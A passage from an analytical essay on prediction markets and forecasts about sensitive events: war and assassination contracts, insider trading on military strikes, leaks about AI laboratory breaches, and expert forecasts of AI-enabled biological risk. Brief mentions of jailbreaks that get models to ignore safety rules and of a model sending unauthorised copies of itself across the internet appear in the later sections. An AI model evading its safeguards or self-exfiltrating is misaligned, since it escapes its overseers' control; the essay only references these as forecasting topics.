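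The number of possible combinations of events grows quickly, and few people want to trade on any one of them. In an early trial with real money, a dozen students made only about a dozen trades over a few days, which Hanson calls a serious failure. The team then tested an automated market maker in the laboratory. Eight yes-or-no events can combine in 256 ways, so a complete forecast needs 255 independent prices. Six traders set that many prices in five minutes, and the market maker gave more accurate results than the methods the team compared it with.

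The team had budgeted $50,000 to subsidise trading, so it planned to limit individual bets to a few tens of dollars, though Looney gives the limit as $100. According to the website, registration would open on 1 August 2003 and trading on 1 October, and the number of traders would grow from 1,000 to at least 10,000 by January. By July the team was unsure of its funding and had decided to start smaller. 100 testers would begin on 1 September with $100 each from the project, and public trading would open on 1 January 2004.

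### The press conference and the cancellation

Polk had put a faint sample trading screen in the background of the website. To make it colourful, he used examples such as the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a missile attack by North Korea. Senator Byron Dorgan read these aloud on 28 July 2003, along with the overthrow of Jordan's king. In the transcript, *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003), Dorgan calls the plan "unbelievably stupid" and Wyden calls it a "federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism".

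The senators thought betting on terrorism was immoral and a waste of public money. They also feared that terrorists would bet on their own attacks to raise funds, or trade to mislead the authorities. According to the website, DARPA would not see traders' identities, and Wyden said this would give terrorists a wall to hide behind. Dorgan asked how the king of Jordan, an ally, would feel about an American government website that took bets on his overthrow.

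Wyden illustrated the profits with a contract on a prime minister's assassination that cost 5 cents and paid $1 if the killing happened. A trader could have bought 2,000 of these contracts at the $100 limit and made $1,900, or spent $30 and made $570. The moral and diplomatic objections did not depend on the stakes, but the small stakes make it hard to see how the market would have financed al-Qaeda, even though a group with many accounts could have made more.

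The Pentagon ended the programme the next morning. According to the Southeast Missourian's *Pentagon dumps plan for futures market in Mideast terrorism*, Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz told critics at a Senate hearing, "I share your shock at this kind of program", but praised DARPA for its imagination. In the agency's official explanation, *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), its director said the programme had always faced hard problems, such as whether adversaries could manipulate prices and whether people would keep trading once the authorities used the market to prevent attacks. He no longer thought it made sense to continue in light of the recent concerns, but the explanation included no moral objection.

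The cancellation was also part of an older dispute over the office in charge of the market. That office, led by the retired admiral John Poindexter, was also developing Total Information Awareness, a project to find terrorists by searching databases about ordinary Americans. The Senate had already voted to cut the office's funding over privacy, but the House of Representatives had not, and Wyden said openly that he wanted to settle the matter. Poindexter soon resigned. The market might have survived a similar press conference if a less unpopular office had been in charge of it.

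### Where the designers and the critics disagreed

Hanson says the senators falsely claimed that people would bet on individual terrorist attacks. The planned contracts support Hanson's account, since most concerned growth, unrest and military activity, and the one on terrorism would have covered total casualties. Looney also thinks contracts on attacks or assassinations were unlikely ever to appear.

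The senators misjudged what the market would mostly contain, but the government's own documents gave them good reason to think it might include attacks. In May 2003 DARPA had used a biological attack on Israel as an example when it described the wider programme to Congress. When the senators went public, the agency defended the research as a way to "predict and thereby prevent terrorist attacks", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trading on the Future of Terror* (2003). The plans also allowed for contracts on specific events as situations arose.

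Wyden admitted that the statement was based only on the website, but said he had written to ask for more details of the programme and received no reply. Hanson complains that in the day before the cancellation, nobody from Congress asked the designers whether the charges were true or whether they could drop the offensive parts.

Dropping them would probably have done little harm. Looney argues that such a market works best where many people each know something relevant, as with Saudi Arabia's economic growth, and worst on immediate threats, where traders would mostly react to rumour and emotion. He illustrates the uncertainty with two space shuttle disasters. After Challenger exploded in 1986, investors quickly drove down the shares of the company that had made the faulty part, months before the official inquiry named it. After Columbia was lost in 2003, they sold shares in that company's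 successor, which fell by more than 11%, but investigators focused on foam insulation from a tank made by Lockheed Martin, whose shares had fallen only about 3%.

Some critics doubted that the market would have opened. Daniel (2003), in *Hayekian markets reconsidered*, pointed out that two months before trading was due to start, the website consisted of five static pages. A commenter on Econlib (2005) added that a public exchange needs dispute rules, custody of deposits and money-laundering checks, and saw no sign of these. Hanson replied that the team had tested prototype software and had made a lot of progress on the other issues. The outcry ended the project before the planned opening.

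Betting on the Middle East continued after the cancellation. Months earlier Tradesports, an Irish betting site, had begun taking bets on when Saddam Hussein would lose power, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Toward A Bettor Future* (2003). The economist Eric Zitzewitz estimated that about $1.5 million changed hands in the site's market on whether war would be averted. He found the prices useful because they helped to separate the effect of war news on the stock market from that of ordinary economic news. The United States lost a planned source of forecasts, mostly on duller subjects than those behind the scandal, while a private company kept offering contracts closer to the ones the senators had condemned.

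### Hanson's study of the press coverage

In 2005 Hanson tried to settle who had been right by studying the press. The study, *The Informed Press Favored the Policy Analysis Market*, covered 396 articles. Independent raters scored each one on a seven-point scale, according to how favourable an impression it gave of the market. Hanson then compared these scores with six signs that a writer was well informed:

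- the article mentioned someone with first-hand knowledge
- it appeared longer after the scandal
- it was longer
- it was a news report and not an opinion piece
- the publication was prestigious
- the publication came out less often, such as monthly instead of daily

Each of the six signs was associated with more favourable coverage. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in the blog post *terrorism futures*, a statistical model that combined all six predicted that a 2,000-word news article would give a solidly favourable impression if it mentioned an insider and appeared in a prestigious monthly 100 days after the scandal.

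Hanson's choice of what counted as a sign of being informed may have been biased, because he had helped to build the market. Using independent raters prevents bias in the scores but not in that choice. The first sign is the most doubtful, because people with first-hand knowledge had mostly worked on the project. An article that mentioned them was therefore likely to include their defence of it, however much the reporter knew.

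The more favorable tone of later articles also has more than one possible explanation. A commenter on Econlib suggested that it takes longer to work out a justification for a bad idea. Or most critics may have had no reason to keep writing after the cancellation, while people who regretted it did. The study still gives some reason to distrust the first day's headlines, because several of the signs that an article was well informed, such as length and news style, have no obvious link to the designers. It cannot show that the market was safe, because there had been no trading for journalists to examine.

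Another commenter raised a problem that better reporting would not have solved. If the public distrusted the market, the public and politicians would also have distrusted its forecasts. On this view, public disgust makes a forecast less useful even when the disgust rests on a misunderstanding.

### Polymarket's contract on a nuclear explosion

On 3 March 2026, Polymarket posted on X that its traders saw a 22% chance of a nuclear detonation that year. After an angry response, it deleted the post and removed the contract (The Block, *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash*, 2026). Critics called the bet ghoulish and said people with secret military information could profit from it.

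Many readers probably took the 22% as the chance of nuclear war, but the contract also paid out for tests and accidents, according to the wording in Struct's *Nuclear weapon detonation by December 31*. Manifold's *Nuclear weapon used offensively in 2026*, which covered only attacks, stood at 5% in April and 2% in May. If the April figure was about right, tests and accidents accounted for roughly 17 of the 22 percentage points. Polymarket could have avoided much of the alarm by describing its contract accurately.

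Reports differ on how much people traded. The Block reported at least $650,000, the Daily Dot (2026) more than $847,000, and 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* close to $1 million. These figures count the same contract again each time it changes hands, so they do not show how much anyone could have won.

The question had probably been available for months before the post on X drew attention to it, although 404 Media describes the bet as lasting a few hours. The contract's terms suggest the earlier start. Struct's *Nuclear weapon detonation by March 31* describes a version covering explosions from 17 December 2025, and Struct's *Nuclear weapon detonation by June 30* describes one covering explosions from 5 November. Polymarket had also run an equivalent contract for 2025 that reached its deadline, according to Orrery's *Nuclear weapon detonation in 2025?*.

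Some traders appeared to have used secret information, but on other contracts. Bubblemaps, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, had identified several new accounts that made about $1 million by betting on American strikes against Iran shortly before they happened. Nobody produced similar evidence about the nuclear contract. The most plausible insider would have been an official who knew the date of a nuclear test, because a government is very unlikely to start a nuclear war to profit from a bet.

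The main loss was a public price and its history. 404 Media noted that Polymarket had archived the page instead of closing the market, so the usual record disappeared. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites a case from 2022 as evidence that estimates of nuclear risk influence decisions. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, US intelligence agencies saw a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled its troops in Kherson. But an official weighing that risk needed a forecast about one battle, and a price that combined tests, accidents and attacks anywhere in the world would have helped very little.

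The public could still find forecasts elsewhere. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2027, will a nuclear device be detonated* put almost the same question to forecasters who stake no money, and in December 2025 they gave it a 28.7% chance. Metaculus' *Date of first nuclear detonation* (2022) is due to stay open until 2099. In 2022 Metaculus also recruited a team of experienced forecasters and published their reasons as well as their numbers. They put the chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin that year at 0.35% and the chance of a Russian test at about 7%. Their report was more useful than Polymarket's single figure because it separated the two.

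In late April, Polymarket still had a contract on whether the United States would test a nuclear weapon by 30 September, according to Struct's *Will the U.S. test a nuclear weapon by September 30 2026?*. Such a test would also have settled the contract Polymarket had removed. Only 43 people had traded on the test contract, for a total of $2,696.

### The missing pilots

On Friday 3 April 2026 Iranian forces shot down two American military aircraft. Rescuers found one service member that day, but another was missing for part of the weekend. Polymarket let people bet on which day the pilots would be rescued. Seth Moulton, a congressman and former Marine, called this a "dystopian death market" and pointed out that the missing person could be anyone's friend or relative. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Polymarket apologizes after letting users bet on downed U.S. pilots in Iran* that Polymarket took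 the contract down, said it "should not have been posted" and promised to find out how it had passed the company's checks.

Moulton's objection was moral, and nobody needed further evidence to judge it. The contract could also have caused practical harm. If someone who knew the rescue plan had bet on a particular day, a sudden rise in that day's price could have warned the Iranians searching for the same person. No report suggests that this happened, but a platform would have been wise to remove the contract for this reason alone. The public lost almost no useful information when the contract was removed, because the military already knew far more than the traders and the family could do nothing useful with the odds. The rescue settled the question within days, and no free version of the question is known.

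The apology did not satisfy Moulton, because more than 200 other contracts on the war remained open. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, had defended war contracts the month before by saying that people in the Middle East used them to decide whether to sleep near a bomb shelter. This is the strongest benefit anyone has claimed for these markets, and it is worth checking, because the only evidence for it is messages that Coplan said he received. A bet on a rescue date would not have helped anyone make that decision.

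### Kalshi and the death of Iran's supreme leader

Kalshi had listed a contract on whether Ayatollah Ali Khamenei would be removed from power. On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed him. The contract had a "death carveout", a clause that settled it at the last traded price if he died, so Kalshi did not pay the winners $1 per contract. Tarek Mansour, Kalshi's chief executive, defended the clause as a way to avoid a market on death. Kalshi also offered refunds, according to Rogelberg.

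The clause reduced the reward for a killing without removing it. Suppose a trader had bought at 20 cents and the price reached 35 cents as people began to expect the strikes. The trader would gain 15 cents per contract instead of 80. There is no evidence that anyone with a bet influenced the decision to kill Khamenei, and the clause would have made such influence less profitable.

Information was lost in this case even though the contract stayed open, because the clause changed the meaning of the price. Let r be the chance that a leader leaves office alive before the deadline and d the chance that they die in office. If traders expect the last price before a death to be the same as today's price, P, the contract is worth

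P = r + d × P

which gives

P = r / (1 − d)

If r is 10% and d is 20%, the price is 0.10 / 0.80, or 12.5 cents, but the chance of a change of leader is 30%, more than twice as high. A diplomat who read the price as the chance that Khamenei would lose power would have seriously underestimated that chance, just when an attack was becoming more likely.

Critics of the Policy Analysis Market had anticipated this problem, arguing that public outrage would prevent anyone from collecting on a disaster, so prices would partly reflect doubts about payment. Looney called the argument a straw man, because such contracts were unlikely to exist and a market that refused to pay would lose its traders. Kalshi's contract did exist, and the refusal to pay in full was part of its rules. The organizers of a prediction poll could have asked whether Khamenei would still be in power on a given date and resolved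 the question as usual if he died, without paying anyone for his death.

### What these precedents support

| Case | Alleged harm | Evidence of it | Information lost | Free version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Analysis Market, 2003 | Profits for terrorists, false alarms, immoral bets | None, as nobody had traded | Forecasts for eight countries, of unknown quality | None known at the time |
| Nuclear detonation, 2026 | Insider profits, bad taste | None for this contract | A price that mixed tests with attacks | Good Judgment Open; narrower questions on Manifold and Metaculus |
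| Missing pilots, 2026 | Cruelty to the missing and their families | The bet itself was the offence | Almost none | None known |
| Khamenei, 2026 | Profit from a death | Limited by the contract's rules | The full chance of a change of leader | None known |

We can learn little from these cases about how often such markets cause harm. The Policy Analysis Market never opened, and the contract on the pilots lasted a few days at most. Even if all three contracts from 2026 had run without incident, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 63% per contract. At that rate, three contracts would all avoid serious harm about one time in 20, since (1 − 0.63)³ is about 0.05. Supporters of openness therefore cannot treat the lack of evidence of harm as proof of safety.

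Public anger was also a poor guide to where harm occurred. The best-documented harm from a war contract in 2026 was the death threats against the journalist Emanuel Fabian, which did not involve any of the contracts in the table. The suspicious profits came from bets on the date of air strikes. In October Polymarket removed a contract unrelated to catastrophe, on whether prosecutors would charge any of seven men accused of raping a student at Cornell University. Its trading volume had by then passed $450,000, according to *Polymarket removes contract allowing users to wager on fate of Cornell students* (Cohen, 2026). People seem to object most to bets on the suffering of someone they can picture. A contract on damaged infrastructure may attract little notice and still give someone a reason to cause damage. Polymarket listed its contract on undersea cables seven months after the nuclear one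 was removed.

Public attention could explain the outcry at least as well as money does. Polymarket's contract on an American nuclear test involved real money and survived with 43 traders, while the broader contract ran into trouble only after the company advertised it. The nuclear questions on polling sites, which don't involve money, also stayed open, but the Metaculus question had just 22 forecasters in 2024, so few people would have known about it to complain.

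IARPA's public tournament is the best evidence that removing the bets makes a difference. Its questions about wars and political crises were similar to those DARPA had planned in 2003, but the forecasters had no stake in the events, and the tournament ran for its full four years.

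## Whether forecasts on laboratory breaches expose secrets or help defenders

A prediction market pays the same whether a trader's knowledge comes from careful reading or from a classified briefing. An engineer who learns that someone has copied an AI company's model weights could profit from a contract on laboratory breaches, and the engineer's trades would move a price that the thief can see. The best evidence of how often people trade on such secrets comes from bets on military operations.

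### Trades before secret military operations

Polymarket records its trades on a blockchain, a public ledger that shows account numbers but not their owners. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a non-profit research group, used these records in *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) to study 435,672 contracts that settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. It looked for long shots, which it defined as bets of at least $2,500 within an hour at a price of 35 cents or less. If prices are accurate, no more than 35% of such bets should win. Across the site 14% won, but on military contracts 52% did.

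Many of the winning bets came late. In five of the six two-hour periods before military contracts closed, winning long shots outnumbered losing ones. Eight wallets earned $1.8 million from long shots placed in the days before the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites on 21 June 2025.

The 52% is weaker evidence than it looks because the bets were not independent. The June 2025 strike alone settled 19 long shots on three contracts. One military surprise can make many long shots win at once, even if no trader had inside knowledge.

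The Collective therefore also counted the wallets that won at least 90% of their long shots. These made up 11% of wallets on contracts decided by the public, such as elections, where hardly anyone can know the result in advance, and 18% on contracts decided by a group, such as an army or a central bank. The difference of seven percentage points indicates the possible share of insiders better than the overall win rate does, and it is fairly modest.

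In August the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) extended the work to 78,496 long shots and identified 152 suspicious wallets in military markets. These wallets bet on only one or two types of contract and won at least 75% of their long shots, according to the Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*. The military news site Task & Purpose reports that the wallets bet $2 million, won 97.2% of the time and made $8 million.

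That win rate is partly a product of the definition, which excludes wallets that lost too often. If 1,000 people each make one bet at 20 cents, about 200 will have a perfect record by luck. The definition also misses some suspects. It left out Gannon Van Dyke, a soldier whom prosecutors had already charged, because he built up his position too slowly.

More worryingly, large traders and automated programs seemed to copy the suspicious wallets. Hours before the June 2025 strikes, one program bet $200,000 and one large trader bet $100,000 on the same outcome as a suspected insider. The Collective argues that if traders can spot such bets in time to copy them, foreign intelligence agencies can spot them too. This is plausible, but the Collective does not identify a government that did so, and the strikes went ahead.

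In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir (2026) screened more than 93,000 Polymarket contracts from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each wallet's trading on each contract by five signals: bet size relative to other traders' bets, bet size relative to the wallet's own usual bets, profit, timing, and how consistently the wallet backed one side. The wallets they flagged won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million in unusual profits.

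Profit was one of the five signals used to flag traders, so the selection method again explains some of the high win rate. Mitts and Ofir call the $143 million a lower bound because their method ignores small positions and people who deliberately keep their bets modest. But the figure could be too high, since some of the flagged traders may have been lucky or may have lost money on related bets elsewhere. Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that they cannot see a trader's full portfolio or know what information the trader had.

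Both kinds of evidence exist for the American and Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. Overton and Pan (2026), in *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?*, found that traders bet large sums between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC that an attack was imminent. The first strikes came at 06:15. Mitts and Ofir report that six new wallets together made about $1.2 million by betting on the attack. One account placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance, and made about $553,000.

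The surge in trading has innocent explanations too. It was a Saturday, so anyone who had noticed public signs of an attack had few other places to trade. Interest was also growing. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Geopolitics Wagers Reach Record as Iran War Escalates* (2026) puts bets on geopolitics at $425.4 million for that week, up from $163.9 million the week before, though some of those bets came after the strikes. The new wallets are harder to explain than the total volume, because someone new to the site is unlikely to make a large, accurate bet on one particular day.

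### Prosecutions and faked inside knowledge

Investigators can learn things that a blockchain doesn't record, such as who owns a wallet and what secrets the owner knew. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, Van Dyke helped plan and carry out the operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Prosecutors say he opened a Polymarket account on 26 December 2025, bet about $33,034 on American action in Venezuela and made $409,881 after US forces captured Maduro on 3 January. Three days later he allegedly asked Polymarket to delete the account. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to open on 7 December 2026 (Cohen, 2026, *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster*).

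Israeli authorities have also indicted a civilian and a military reservist over bets that allegedly used wartime secrets. These cases are stronger evidence than any statistical screen because prosecutors can tie a named person to specific information. However, they cover only a tiny part of the suspicious trading.

In other cases nobody knows who made the bets. CBS News reported on a group of accounts that made $2.4 million betting on the Iran war, with a 98% win rate. The analyst who studied them told the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog that there was "no evidence that they are military or Americans at all". The accounts also placed small losing bets, apparently to avoid attention, so a screen based on win rates could miss a careful insider.

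Traders can also pretend to have inside knowledge. The economist Sethi, in *Guessing Games*, describes an account that opened on 14 January 2026 and spent more than $40,000 on contracts that would pay if the United States struck Iran that day. The account paid an average of 15.6 cents per contract, and the price rose as high as 55 cents while the account was buying. The United States did not strike Iran that day, so the contracts were worthless.

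Sethi thinks the trader may well have learned of a real plan that was postponed. The trader might instead have wanted others to copy the bets, and used a second wallet to bet against a strike once the price had risen. At 55 cents, betting against a strike with about 73,000 contracts would have recovered the $40,000. More than 5.58 million contracts were traded in those few hours, so nobody would have noticed. This trick works better when more people believe that insiders use the market.

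### What insiders at AI companies know

The Collective argues that inside knowledge is most dangerous when an institution makes the decision, because many people then help to prepare it. If one politician is choosing a word for a speech, there may be nobody else to leak it. AI companies are institutions of the riskier kind, since researchers, managers, lawyers and suppliers may all know about a new model or a security problem weeks before the public does.

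Some AI lab employees already seem to be betting on prediction markets. The Information reported that four Polymarket accounts made more than $13,000 in December 2025 by predicting that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th. It later fired an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*.

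In May 2026 federal prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using the company's confidential information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. The bets were on Google's annual list of popular searches, not on security. But the accused was a staff information security engineer, according to Arise TV's *Google Engineer Charged With Insider Trading After Allegedly Making $1.2m*. People in such jobs are among the first to learn of a breach.

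Traders can also bet on decisions that directly affect AI safety. On 10 October 2026, Polymarket's price implied a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) told investors in chips and data centres that the chance was too high to ignore. Anthropic's executives, the staff who schedule its training runs and perhaps its computing suppliers would have known much more than most traders about whether a pause was likely. There is no public evidence that any of them traded.

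A sudden rise in that price would have been hard to interpret, because a company might pause after finding a dangerous ability in a model, after someone stole the weights, or to encourage rivals to slow down. Traders would also need to know what counts as a pause, since a company can postpone one large training run and continue with many smaller ones.

An early leak about a breach can make the breach worse. If a planned pause leaked early, the main harm would be that the company lost control over its announcement, and the public might benefit from hearing sooner.

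### How a price jump could warn a thief

A company that discovers an intruder often says nothing at first, while its security team tries to find every account and machine the intruder controls so that it can shut them all down at once. An intruder who learns of the investigation before then can finish copying files, hide evidence or move to a part of the system that nobody is watching.

How much a price jump tells someone depends on what they already know. The calculation uses odds, where a 20% chance is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25:

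new odds = old odds × (chance of a jump if the company has found a breach ÷ chance of a jump if it has not)

Suppose the forecast has a 30% chance of jumping in a given week if the company has found a breach, because an insider might trade, and a 2% chance if the company has not. A jump then multiplies the odds that the company has found a breach by 15.

| Observer | Chance before the jump that the company has found a breach | Chance after the jump |
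|---|---|---|
| A customer with no other information | 0.5% | 7% |
| A thief already inside the company's systems | 20% | 79% |

If the customer reacts, there is still a 93% chance that the alarm is false. The thief, who knows there is a breach to find, has good reason to think the company has found it. These probabilities are invented, but the thief will learn more than the customer under most reasonable assumptions. Other criminals could also infer from the jump that the company has a weakness worth looking for, before anyone has repaired it.

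When a company hides a breach from customers who could protect themselves, an anonymous reporting channel would help those customers more than insider bets on a prediction market, and it would reveal less to the thief. According to Gizmodo, Polymarket and Kalshi have courted insiders because their bets make prices more informative, which has some appeal in such a case. But an employee who goes to a regulator can supply documents and answer questions, while a trade supplies only a number and may come from someone faking inside knowledge.

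A prediction poll whose participants have no inside information avoids most of this danger. Its forecast can still rise or fall with the news, but nobody earns money by revealing an investigation.

### When "no" means only silence

In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but not the public. A forecasting question on whether OpenAI would suffer a breach in 2023 would probably have resolved "no", giving worse scores to the forecasters who had correctly expected one.

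The same problem affects the question in *AI safety forecasting questions* about a model that sends unauthorised copies of itself across the internet. The company that made the model may be the only one to notice.

Let t be the chance of a breach before the deadline, and d the chance that the public learns of it in time if it happens. If false reports are rare, a good forecaster should say

forecast = t × d

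If a breach has a 10% chance of happening and a 30% chance of becoming public if it does, the forecast for a publicly known breach should be 3%. A reader who takes this as the chance of any breach will underestimate that chance by 70%. After the question resolves "no", there is still about a 7% chance (0.07 / 0.97) that a hidden breach occurred.

Laws that require companies to report incidents could increase d, but they help forecasters less than one might expect. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a developer might not have to report that someone had copied the weights for later use.

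The reports are also exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary that combines the incidents and does not identify the companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting critical safety incidents.

Some officials will learn about incidents sooner because of these duties, but a public forecasting question about a named company would still lack a dependable source. California's yearly summary would suit a broader question, such as whether the summary will record at least one incident in 2027, though the answer would cover only what the law defines as an incident. The duties also give more people inside information, so the two states should forbid officials who read the reports from betting on the incidents.

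Better reporting can make security seem to get worse. If a new law raised d from 30% to 60% and t stayed at 10%, the correct forecast would double from 3% to 6% even though breaches were no more common. Question writers can reduce the confusion by asking explicitly about disclosure ("Will an AI company confirm by the end of 2028 that someone stole its model weights?"). They can also allow several extra years for the facts to emerge, though forecasters then wait longer for their scores. In closed forecasting, an auditor with access to confidential reports could settle the question without publishing the answer.

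### The Exploit Prediction Scoring System

Computer security already has a large public forecasting system that seems to help defenders. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will try to exploit a known software flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes new scores every day for every flaw on a standard public list, and anyone can download them for free.

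EPSS uses a statistical model rather than a crowd of forecasters. The model takes in facts about each flaw, such as its age, the software's maker, and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. It learns which of these facts tend to precede attacks by comparing them with attacks that security companies have detected on their customers' networks, and then estimates each flaw's probability of being attacked.

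The forecasts matter because organisations cannot repair every flaw at once. Many used to start with flaws that scored 7 or more out of 10 on a standard severity scale, which measures how much harm a flaw could do rather than how likely attackers are to use it. FIRST compared that rule with EPSS on about 139,000 flaws in October 2023.

| Rule | Share of all flaws to repair | Share of those that attackers tried to exploit within 30 days | Share of all exploited flaws that the rule caught |
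|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of 7 or more | 57.4% | 4.0% | 82.2% |
| EPSS probability of 10% or more | 2.7% | 65.2% | 63.2% |

An organisation that used EPSS would have had about one-twentieth as many flaws to repair. It would also have missed more than a third of the flaws that attackers used, compared with less than a fifth under the severity rule. An organisation with more staff could repair more of the exploited flaws by choosing a lower threshold. These figures count only detected attacks, so the problem of silence affects EPSS too.

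In principle, attackers could use EPSS scores as a list of promising flaws. No case of this is publicly known, though it would be hard to detect. Attackers would also gain little, because a high score often reflects published attack code or attacks that have already begun. Manipulation may be the greater danger. In 2024 a researcher at the security company Morphisec used fake social media posts and an empty code repository to move an old flaw's score from the 41st percentile to the 51st.

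The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is good evidence that publishing probabilities about attacks can be worthwhile, even when the forecasts rank specific software flaws. But EPSS works under favourable conditions. The flaws are already public, a fix is usually available, and thousands of organisations can use the forecasts. The forecasts draw on public facts and detected attacks, and nobody wins a bet by revealing a secret. Attackers also exploit thousands of flaws a month, so FIRST, which runs EPSS, can check whether the probabilities are accurate. A forecast that a named AI company will lose its model weights next week has none of these advantages.

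### Broad and narrow questions about breaches

An insider can earn more from a narrower contract. The Collective compared 56 contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025.

| Period the contract covered | Average price of "yes" | Profit from a winning $1,000 bet |
|---|---|---|
| One day | $0.10 | $9,000 |
| More than a day and up to a week | $0.25 | $3,000 |
| More than a week | $0.43 | $1,325 |

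Ordinary traders find it hard to guess the exact day of an attack, so the price for each day is low, and someone who has seen the plan can buy with little risk. A security engineer would have the same advantage with a contract on a laboratory breach in a particular week, and a thief could infer from a jump in its price that the company was about to act or make an announcement.

A forecast that names the company is more useful to its customers and rivals, but criminals can also learn from it where other people expect security to fail. Naming one of the company's systems is worse, because the question itself then reveals a possible way in, and few outsiders could put that detail to good use.

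A question on whether any of the five largest AI companies will confirm a theft of model weights within three years avoids most of these problems. Insurers could use the forecast to set prices, and governments could use it to decide how much protection to require. Even with this broad wording, a thief inside one of the five companies may guess that a sudden jump in the forecast concerns their own theft. A prediction poll that updates its published forecast only every few months would reveal less.

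The company's security team needs to know which of its systems is most likely to fail and how soon. It can get that forecast privately from its staff and outside testers, who know far more about those systems than the public does.

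## Whether questions about AI and biological weapons instruct attackers

A forecast about biological weapons could help someone who wants to do harm but doubts that it is possible or hasn't decided how, whereas a forecast about a laboratory breach mainly helps a thief who is already at work. Karger and colleagues wanted criteria for finding questions that help good actors without helping bad ones. The amount of detail in a question is a promising criterion, because defence planners often need less detail than an attacker does.

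### The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study

The most complete public forecasts of biological uplift come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, released in July 2025. The study included 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, 27 of whom had worked on both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 22 top generalist forecasters. All of them estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 killing more than 100,000 people.

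They then repeated the estimate for 13 hypothetical advances in AI. In one, an AI system matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in laboratory experiments. In others, AI enabled a given share of non-experts to make a live virus.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top virologists on the test | 1.5% |
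| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards in force | 0.4% |

The last row includes two kinds of safeguards. AI companies would keep their model weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Governments would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders. AI added 0.95 percentage points to the risk without the safeguards, and the safeguards removed 0.85 points of that increase, or about nine-tenths.

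Most of the experts expected AI to reach these abilities between 2030 and 2040. But when the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio compared AI with virologists on the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team by April 2025. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025 2026* reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now outperform human experts on the test.

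It is tempting to conclude that the real risk must therefore have been 1.5% a year all along. For a single consistent forecaster, the first estimate is an average over the cases in which AI does and does not reach the ability in time. If c is the chance that it does,

0.3% = c × 1.5% + (1 − c) × (risk if it does not)

The last term cannot be negative, so c is at most 0.3 / 1.5, or 20%. (This limit need not hold exactly for a group's medians.) An expert who gave these figures thought the advance was unlikely, and might have imagined that an AI capable of it would be far more useful to an attacker than o3 turned out to be.

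### The laboratory trial and the 2026 update

The institute's next survey suggests that experts did not raise their estimate to 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. AI had passed the virology test months earlier, but the median estimate was still 0.3%. The new question was slightly broader because it also counted $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the figure. The two panels differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but it is a good reason not to quote 1.5% as the present risk.

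The survey accompanied a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models, a few of which had their biological safeguards removed. The forecasters predicted how many novices in each group would complete the three most important tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
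|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The specialists did worst, but there were only 17 virologists, so this may be chance. The trial was also small. If the two groups were about equal in size, there were roughly five successes without AI and four with it, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also used models from summer 2025, and today's are much more capable.

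After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. The median forecaster would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that a quarter of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. The forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030, but the earlier panel's error about the virology test is a reason to distrust forecasts of such slow progress.

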